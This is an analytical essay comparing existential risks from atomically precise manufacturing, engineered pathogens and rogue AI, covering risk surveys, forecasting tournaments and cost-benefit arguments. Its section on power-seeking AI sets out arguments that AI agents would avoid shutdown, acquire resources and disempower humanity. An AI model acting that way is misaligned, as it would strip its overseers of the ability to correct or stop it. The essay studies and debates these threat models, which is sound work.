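# Choosing between existential risks: regulating nanotechnology, containing engineered biology or preventing rogue AI

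## The choice and the three risks it concerns

Existential risk prioritisation is the task of dividing limited money, expertise and political attention among dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Three of those dangers come from nanotechnology, engineered biology and artificial intelligence (AI), technologies that people are developing or hope to develop. A funder with $10 million could pay lawyers and chemists to work out rules for advanced nanotechnology, improve the detection of disease outbreaks, or fund research into keeping AI systems under human control. Making any one grant means giving up whatever the best alternative grant would have achieved. A funder who splits the money must still decide how much each problem gets.

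### Existential and survivable catastrophes

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). A global danger is "endurable" if humanity could recover from the damage or cope with it. It is "terminal", and therefore an existential risk, if it would cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential.

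The number of deaths alone does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classes a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though either would be horrible. By the same reasoning, a pandemic that killed a third of all people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even with far fewer deaths.

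Probability here is subjective, meaning the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be certain. The same reasoning applies to nanotechnology, where experts disagree about whether the feared machines are possible. Someone who can't rule the danger out has to give it some weight, though this doesn't settle how much.

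### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Much of it concerns nanomaterials that already exist, such as carbon nanotubes, which regulators treat mainly as a toxicity risk. The existential worry is about atomically precise manufacturing (APM), also called molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would make large products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. The engineer Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, envisions a desktop "nanofactory" that would build objects from data files, much as a 3D printer does. It would take in common elements such as carbon and oxygen and use arrays of tiny moving parts to guide reactive molecules into position.

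*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports no scientific consensus on whether APM could ever work. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered Drexler's calculations. It named no specific flaw in them but did not accept them as a reliable guide to what future machines could do.

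The foundation's staff knew of arguments that APM could cause a global catastrophe, but they knew of no such arguments about today's nanomaterials. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had similarly told them that industrial accidents and new types of chemicals are real hazards but most likely not catastrophic ones (Open Philanthropy, 2014). A grant for nanoparticle toxicology may therefore be worthwhile but do almost nothing to reduce existential risk.

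The better-known fear about APM is "grey goo", in which tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the biosphere to make copies of themselves. Writers disagree about whether this could happen by accident. Joy (2000), a computer scientist, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that it could start with a simple laboratory mishap. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that such a machine would need deliberate design, and Phoenix thought that building one would serve no practical purpose. Bostrom adds that engineers could make an accident extremely unlikely by avoiding self-replication, making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, confining them to sealed environments, or designing them so that almost any mutation stops them working.

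The engineers seem to have the better case on accidents, since Joy argues from the general danger of self-replication and not from any particular design. But the safeguards only help if people use them. Bostrom points out that nuclear technology could in principle have stayed peaceful, but military pressure produced large arsenals on hair-trigger alert. Safeguards also don't stop someone who wants to destroy the biosphere.

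Drexler and Phoenix both regard grey goo as less likely than other risks from APM, and expect it to arrive later. One of those other risks is cheap mass production of weapons, which is a concern because a nanofactory could make more nanofactories. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, if each factory copied itself in a day, one would become a billion in a month, provided somebody supplied the feedstock (thirty doublings give 2^30, or about 1.07 billion). Drexler proposes a faster rate, with productive capital doubling in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

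That many factories could make any weapons their owners had designs for. Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that the products might include new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A small group could then arm itself on a scale that only states can manage now. Two rival states might also enter an arms race. Bostrom reports an argument that this race would be less stable than the nuclear one, because each side would have overriding reasons to keep building and, in a crisis, to strike first.

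### Engineered biology

Engineered biology is the deliberate design or alteration of organisms, including pathogens more dangerous than natural ones. Living things already copy themselves and biologists already alter them, so it needs no speculative machinery. Joy worried that genetic engineering gives people the power to create a plague, whether through a military programme, a terrorist act or an accident. Bostrom imagines a tyrant, a terrorist or a "lunatic" building or obtaining a pathogen in order to release it.

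Accidents can happen when a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory or when researchers make an organism more dangerous than they intended. Bostrom gives an example of the second kind. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. Nobody can withdraw information once it is public, so containing the organism addresses only part of the danger.

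Most outbreaks, including most engineered ones, would presumably leave enough survivors to rebuild, which makes them endurable in Bostrom's terms. To cause an existential catastrophe, a pathogen would have to kill nearly everybody or damage civilisation so badly that the survivors never recovered.

### Rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and that people cannot correct or stop. If an operator can switch off a faulty system, its failure is an ordinary accident. In Bostrom's illustration, the makers of a superintelligence (a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people) mistakenly turn a subgoal into its supreme goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem and, without malice, it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

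Joy reprints a slower version by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and was uncomfortable to find some merit in his reasoning. In this version, people hand over one decision after another to machines because the machines make better decisions, until turning them off would amount to suicide. This is a borderline case under the definition, because people lose control but the machines need not be pursuing any aim that their makers didn't intend.

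Human misuse of AI is a different danger from rogue AI. A small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose its goals and impose the group's values on everyone else, a scenario that Bostrom lists separately from superintelligence with faulty goals. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, listing humans losing control of autonomous systems as one risk and dictators or others using AI to concentrate power as another.

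The remedies for the two problems can conflict. An AI system that always obeyed its owner would remove the danger of loss of control, but it would also be an ideal tool for a would-be dictator. A budget line called "AI safety" may cover both problems, so anyone who compares it with spending on pandemics needs to know which of them the money is for.

### Regulation and mitigation

Regulating a technology means restraining what people do with it, through measures such as licences, inspections or bans. Mitigating a risk means making the bad outcome less likely or less severe. Regulation is one way to do this, and technical research is another. For pandemics, Bostrom recommends disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes, rehearsals of emergency quarantine, and research into vaccines and antiviral drugs, hardly any of which is regulation. For AI, mitigation includes research into building systems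 that keep to the aims people give them.

Choosing between "regulating nanotechnology" and "mitigating rogue AI" therefore means comparing one way of reducing the first risk with every way of reducing the second. A fairer comparison would use the best available work on each risk, whether or not it involves a law.

Regulation also suits some hazards better than others. In Bostrom's example, an imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal to humanity. Inspectors would have little to look for, since atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would not need rare isotopes or large, conspicuous plants. Even if most countries outlawed a dangerous design, any country that went ahead could still endanger them.

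Yet there are few alternatives to regulating APM. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no technical research agenda for reducing its risks, though two institutes had already proposed such agendas for AI. He did suggest one technical safeguard, a nanofactory that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Even this would probably require regulation, because somebody would have to stop people from building unrestricted ones.

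### Who faces the choice

A government can pass laws, sign treaties and spend on all three problems at once. But it answers to its own citizens, and Bostrom describes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. Everyone benefits whoever pays, so each state is tempted to let others pay. This is less of a problem for biosecurity, because the measures that reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic also help against ordinary epidemics. Bostrom thought that giving these measures a larger share of defence budgets would probably be cost-effective even if the risk of extinction were ignored.

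A foundation can't legislate, and it may find little it wants to fund even when it takes a risk seriously. Open Philanthropy's staff considered what a philanthropist might do about APM: convene scientists to settle whether it is feasible, support policy research, pay for development of the technology, or monitor the field. Policy research might achieve little before scientists agree on feasibility. The physicist Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field, but the staff were unsure whether faster progress would be good.

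A researcher choosing a career can't divide her working life among three fields in proportion to their importance, so her skills and temperament matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* recommends a background in chemistry, physics, biology or materials science, and a willingness to work on a speculative problem without much guidance. A chemist with that temperament might do more good working on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) than on AI, even if she believes AI is the greater danger. Choosing APM for her own career wouldn't commit her to advising a foundation to fund it.

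### How the comparison has changed

Around 2000, nanotechnology ranked alongside or above AI in comparisons of existential risks. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem. He argued that their products could all replicate themselves and that people could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the large facilities and rare materials that nuclear weapons required.

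Two years later, Bostrom ranked sudden extinction scenarios, placing deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion. An Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited still included a chapter on nanotechnology, Phoenix and Treder's *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008).

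Drexler, the field's founder, did not welcome all of the attention. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and diverted it from serious issues such as strategic competition.

Lists of this kind now seldom give nanotechnology a prominent place. 80,000 Hours has ranked advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016, and its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. The version that Small Wars Journal (2026) reposted in January begins with power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) appears among the "other pressing problems" in 80,000 Hours' topic index, with three items listed under it. The organisation once rated work on APM "Potentially top depending on fit" and now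 rates it "Sometimes recommended", which may be a demotion or little more than a change of labels.

The reversal is partly due to a change in the question. Bostrom ordered scenarios by how likely they were to cause extinction. 80,000 Hours looks for problems on which additional people would do the most good, so a problem can rank low because there is little useful work to do on it yet. It argues against prioritizing APM largely on these grounds, since the technology may prove infeasible, present work may come too early to affect its course, and warning signs will very likely appear before it arrives. The low level of investment in developing APM also makes the problem less urgent. By contrast, 80,000 Hours reports that AI has advanced faster than its staff anticipated in 2016.

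## How large each risk is thought to be

An estimate of an existential risk needs an outcome, a cause and a period, as in "a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100". Someone who agrees completely with that estimate might also give "a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years", because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers permanent ruin that leaves people alive, and the next hundred years run well past 2100. Ranking risks by size makes sense only if the probabilities use the same outcome and period for each cause.

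Ranking the risks by expected deaths can give a different order. The expected deaths from a cause are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. This measure gives a lot of weight to disasters that most people survive and almost none to a permanent tyranny that kills few people.

### The 2008 survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, provides an early set of figures. It reports guesses about disasters before 2100 by participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The table gives the median answers. Its last column gives a rough minimum for expected deaths, assuming a world population of 8 billion and the lowest death toll in each band.

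| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 450 million |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 400 million |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 580 million |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 240 million |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 170 million |
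| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 45 million |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 54 million |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 12 million |

For engineered pandemics, the 2% chance of extinction contributes 160 million expected deaths, and the further 8% chance of a billion or more contributes 80 million. (Medians from separate questions need not fit together, so the sums are only illustrative.)

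Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI were the most likely causes of extinction, with equal chances, and engineered pandemics were much less likely. Of these three, they rated engineered pandemics the most likely to kill a million people and AI the least likely. War ranks first by expected deaths. Natural pandemics rank above nanotechnology accidents on this measure, although respondents thought them one-tenth as likely to cause extinction. These rankings depend heavily on the average death toll assumed for disasters that kill more than a billion people but do not cause extinction. If that average were 3 billion, engineered pandemics and AI would each have about 400 million expected deaths.

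Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on the results. They left out blank answers, though some blanks may have meant zero, and did not report how many people responded. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. On the last day, Eliezer Yudkowsky was scheduled to speak on AI, followed by Treder and Phoenix on molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when it comes easily to mind, among the probable biases. This bias may well have raised the figure for nanotechnology.

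### Ord's table and the Persuasion Tournament

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 for all causes together. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology. MichaelA notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord included it in "other anthropogenic risks", a group he put at 1 in 50 overall. The group also contains dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord's estimate for nanotechnology can therefore be at most 2%, a fifth of his figure for AI, and would be 0.4% if the group's risk were split equally among its five members.

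Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A third of his AI estimate equals his estimate for engineered pandemics, so even by his own margin of error, AI may not be the larger risk. MichaelA thinks a factor of three is too narrow for a subject like this. He also can't tell whether the AI estimate covers only systems that seize control or also obedient systems used by a malicious owner, which would make it a poor measure of the risk from rogue AI.

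Ord's table records one man's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to find out what a larger group would conclude. The 169 participants forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI. Some were specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the two groups to converge after arguing with each other.

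In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. Catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

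The ranking of causes again depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.1%), but thought AI about five times more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). For engineered pathogens they gave 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, presumably because they expected some people to survive. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is over 300 times their extinction figure for pathogens. His wider definition of the outcome explains some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

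Medians also don't show how much individuals disagreed. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that, with seven people excluded, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction ranged from under one in a million to 37%.

It isn't obvious which group to believe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common subject, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas. The experts may also have known more about the dangers.

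### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The newer surveys mostly concern AI alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, which lets participants revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years on present trends. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five areas stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. An event could meet that definition without killing anyone, so these figures can't be compared with Ord's.

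Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, asked of an audience at Harvard University before an event on the subject. These people had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

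Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%. Many people who give such figures don't specify a time period, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control. The newer numbers show that many informed people take the danger from AI seriously. They include no estimate for nanotechnology, so they can't be used to update a comparison with it.

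### Why nanotechnology fell down the lists

The estimated risk from nanotechnology fell from 5% for weapons alone in 2008 to some part of Ord's 2% in 2020. Nobody seems to have shown in that time that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is impossible, which would have explained the fall. The question was still open when Open Philanthropy looked into it in 2015.

There is better evidence that progress is slow. 80,000 Hours cites the low level of investment, and Drexler said in 2014 that anyone watching the field would see advances such as stiffer nanostructures and machines with more moving parts well before the technology matured. At the time, he thought a secret project was implausible. If APM is further off than people assumed in 2008, the chance that it causes a catastrophe before a given date should be lower. But expecting a warning is little help in estimating how bad the technology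 would be once it existed.

People discussed nanotechnology less as an existential risk after about 2010, with little public explanation of why. The people making the lists also changed, so the two figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. Classification may explain part of the fall, because someone who thinks of APM mainly as a cheap way to make weapons could count the resulting deaths under war.

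Slow progress and a shift of attention therefore both have some support as explanations, but new evidence against feasibility has none. How much each contributed is unknown.

### Overlap, scoring and anchoring

The risk categories in the 2008 survey overlap. If a rogue AI designed a pathogen and killed everybody with it, that would count under both superintelligent AI and engineered pandemics. A war fought with nanotechnology weapons would also count twice, as would any nuclear war.

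Suppose the figures are 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and one percentage point of each is the same AI-made pandemic. If nothing else overlaps, the chance of a catastrophe from either cause is 12%, not 13%. Whoever compiles the list could avoid counting that pandemic twice by recording 10% and 2%, or 9% and 3%. But a funder couldn't decide what to pay for from either version, because better defences against pathogens or better control of AI might stop the AI-made pandemic, whichever risk it is counted under.

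Forecasts of extinction are hard to score, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. Survival would also provide almost no evidence about which forecast was better. If humanity reaches 2100, that would favour a forecast of a 1% chance of extinction by then over a forecast of 6% by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1, because the two forecasts gave survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.94.

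The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run questions would show whose long-run views to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

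This is probably weak evidence for the experts' greater fear of AI, since a person who expects AI to advance slowly has less reason to expect a disaster from it this century. But the groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Knowing that AI will become capable also doesn't settle whether people will lose control of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that experts who forecast human-level AI know the technology but have no track record against which to check their forecasts.

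Published estimates also influence later ones. MichaelA says he moved his own views considerably towards Ord's after learning what Ord thought. That may be sensible, but if many people do it, a later survey that agrees with Ord provides little independent support. 80,000 Hours later reprinted the 2008 figures in an article on extinction risk, and a reader who saw nanotechnology weapons at the top asked what anyone was doing about them. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation didn't necessarily think the risk was that high.

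Even the format of a question can anchor people's answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect was so large that even a much weaker one could matter.

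### The dispute over power-seeking AI

Where no record of past events exists, an estimate depends on arguments. One of the main arguments behind the high figures for rogue AI is that capable systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges it in a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who makes six claims about the period to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
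2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the goals people want will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The claims about misalignment and power-seeking usually rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure cancer and an agent that wants to make paperclips both do better if they stay switched on and acquire resources. Thorstad accepts that power is useful in this way but denies that agents will therefore pursue it at any cost. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people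 and the law. Carlsmith's argument needs what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to an extent that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

One argument for this starts from failures in training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems and come nowhere near disempowering humanity. Language models understand instructions far better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer about what it would do is a poor guide to what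 an agent does over a long task with real tools.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) also argue mathematically that an agent does better by staying switched on under "most" goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and can never leave the shutdown state. To define "most", they imagine shuffling the rewards among the states. In a simple case, the agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles. More generally, they prove that when one choice leads to a region with more options than another, the larger region is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as the smaller one.

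Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would go on to take resources from others. He also suggests that the danger might be easy to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can't escape. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning most goals would favour entering it. If a clever agent would see that all these states are equivalent, then counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent will do.

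Thorstad's last objection seems the strongest. Shuffling rewards shows what agents with other values would do, but a real agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values on paper doesn't show that he nearly became a robber, because upbringing, like training, makes some values far more likely than others.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea against an earlier version of this critique, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He considers an agent whose goals are completely unknown and which always chooses the option with the highest expected value by those goals. He defines power, roughly, as having a wider range of possible outcomes to choose from. On several precise versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more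 likely to choose an option that gives it more power than one that gives it less.

But Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. For example, one option might let an agent rule out any single outcome, while another lets it make any single outcome more likely. An agent that would be happy with almost anything prefers the first, because it can rule out the one outcome it hates, but an agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second. Nobody can say which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

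The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent would find such power attractive whatever its goals, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the downsides of trying are too great. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative if some AI system will have a good chance of dominating everyone else, and much less so if there are many rivals and none can hope to dominate.

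Tarsney's result defends part of Carlsmith's argument but doesn't answer Thorstad's strongest objection. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, or that aligning them will be hard. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic, and in a reply to their critics they call the record of existing alignment techniques uninspiring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is closer to Thorstad, and finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions before it supports a prediction of catastrophic failure to shut AI systems down. The disagreement is about how reliably training can produce safe goals, and whether any system will get the chance to dominate. Philosophical argument alone probably can't settle either question.

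Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the amount of political concern about AI calls for a correspondingly strong argument. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden on those who want to dismiss the risk, since wrongly ignoring it could kill eight billion people. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable danger. Doubts about an argument for AI risk would hardly bring anyone's estimate down that far. But Price's rule applies just as well to engineered pathogens and nanotechnology weapons, so it can justify taking rogue AI seriously without showing that it is the largest of the three risks.

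## Costs, benefits and the value of additional effort

The size of a risk sets an upper limit on the good anyone can do by working on it, but most grants will remove only a small part of the risk. Cost-benefit analysis compares that small part with its cost. The benefit is the fall in the probability of the disaster multiplied by the value of what the disaster would destroy. A grant passes the test if:

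fall in probability × value of what is saved > cost

Suppose $10 million spent on outbreak detection would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. The benefit would exceed the cost if preventing the catastrophe for certain would be worth more than $10 trillion.

The judge Richard Posner tried to estimate that value when he assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he used what people will pay to avoid small risks of death to value each life at $50,000, or $300 trillion for everyone alive. He then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. On his figures, the collider's costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* calls his analysis fragile and questions his decision to price lives by what people pay to avoid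 very unlikely deaths.

### When the value of survival cancels

If the catastrophes are equally bad, a funder choosing between AI, engineered biology and nanotechnology doesn't need Posner's $600 trillion estimate of the cost of extinction. The funder only needs to compare how much each grant lowers the probability of catastrophe per dollar. Suppose $10 million would lower the risk from AI by two in a million or the risk from pathogens by one in a million. The AI grant would do twice as much good even if extinction cost a thousand times Posner's estimate, because the same value multiplies both sides of the comparison. The estimate does matter when the alternative is a hospital or a tax cut.

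*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects multiplying the probability of ruin by its harm. It argues that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss doesn't help in choosing between risks, since a 10% chance of an infinite loss and a 0.01% chance of one are equally bad. It would also rule out most precautions. A ban on AI research might delay a vaccine and so raise the risk from pandemics very slightly, which would also count as an infinite harm. Someone who thinks ruin is incomparably bad can still try to make its total probability as low as possible with the resources available, which means comparing how much each dollar reduces that probability.

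### When it does not cancel

Biosecurity has benefits even if no pathogen ever threatens extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that the chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is about 1% each year. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year to that country alone. Shulman and Thornley recommend pandemic measures that would cost less than this, and they think a cut of that size is easily achievable. If they are right, the expected savings from fewer such pandemics would cover the cost of the measures, even without counting the reduction in extinction risk.

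Counting these other benefits can change the order of priorities. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. A government trying to save its citizens' lives should therefore care much more about nuclear weapons than a foundation concerned only with existential risk should.

Regulation can also have costs that never appear in a budget. Suppose a licensing rule for AI costs $5 million a year to run but also delays medicines, which costs patients $2 billion. Patients then bear nearly all of the rule's cost. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which is also about collider experiments, accepts that avoiding risk isn't free and that new scientific knowledge has value. It adds that a cost-benefit argument can show at most that a risk is worth taking, not that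 it is negligible.

The benefits forgone by banning atomically precise manufacturing (APM) are as speculative as the danger. If there is a 10% chance that the technology can work, a permanent ban has a 10% chance of preventing its disasters and a 10% chance of giving up its cheap goods. Doubt about feasibility shrinks the expected benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. But it does weaken the case for spending money now on inspectors and lawyers, who have to be paid even if the technology turns out to be impossible.

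### A case without the far future

Many arguments for reducing existential risk are based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't rely on these arguments, partly because many citizens reject the premise and partly because the arguments would justify policies that voters would not tolerate for long. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies cut off from the rest of the world, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies.

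They argue instead that the methods American agencies already use for road safety and pollution justify much more spending. Their calculation covers a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people:

1. A set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. Together, the measures would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
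3. With a world population under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. Among 330 million Americans, the measures would save at least 181,500 lives on average.
4. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved through small reductions in risk at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest figure, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
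5. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if only those people were counted. With less cautious assumptions (a fall of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

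The measures pass at any price per life within the department's range, but on the cautious assumptions they would fail below about $4.3 million per life, and at Posner's $50,000 the benefit would be less than $5 billion. The second step is the most doubtful. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates, which imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade from the three causes. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of that risk, which seems modest, but a fall of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from treaties, detection networks and research grants. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

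The total doesn't show which of the risks a government should work on. Of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for biology and at most $10 billion is for AI. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of its parts would fail alone. This package also leaves out nanotechnology.

On cautious assumptions, each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth about $646 million to the United States. A $10 million programme on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would pass a cost-benefit test if it lowered the chance this decade by about one in 65 million. Hardly anyone could prove that a serious proposal would achieve less than that. The test is therefore good evidence that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but a government with a fixed budget would still have to rank the proposals that pass.

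Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government following this test would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave the far future overwhelming weight. They say the most promising work on AI and pandemics already passes the test, and further measures would be much less effective. Refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild, are an exception because they would save few people alive today. Even so, if Americans were each willing to give $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the test would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

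### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

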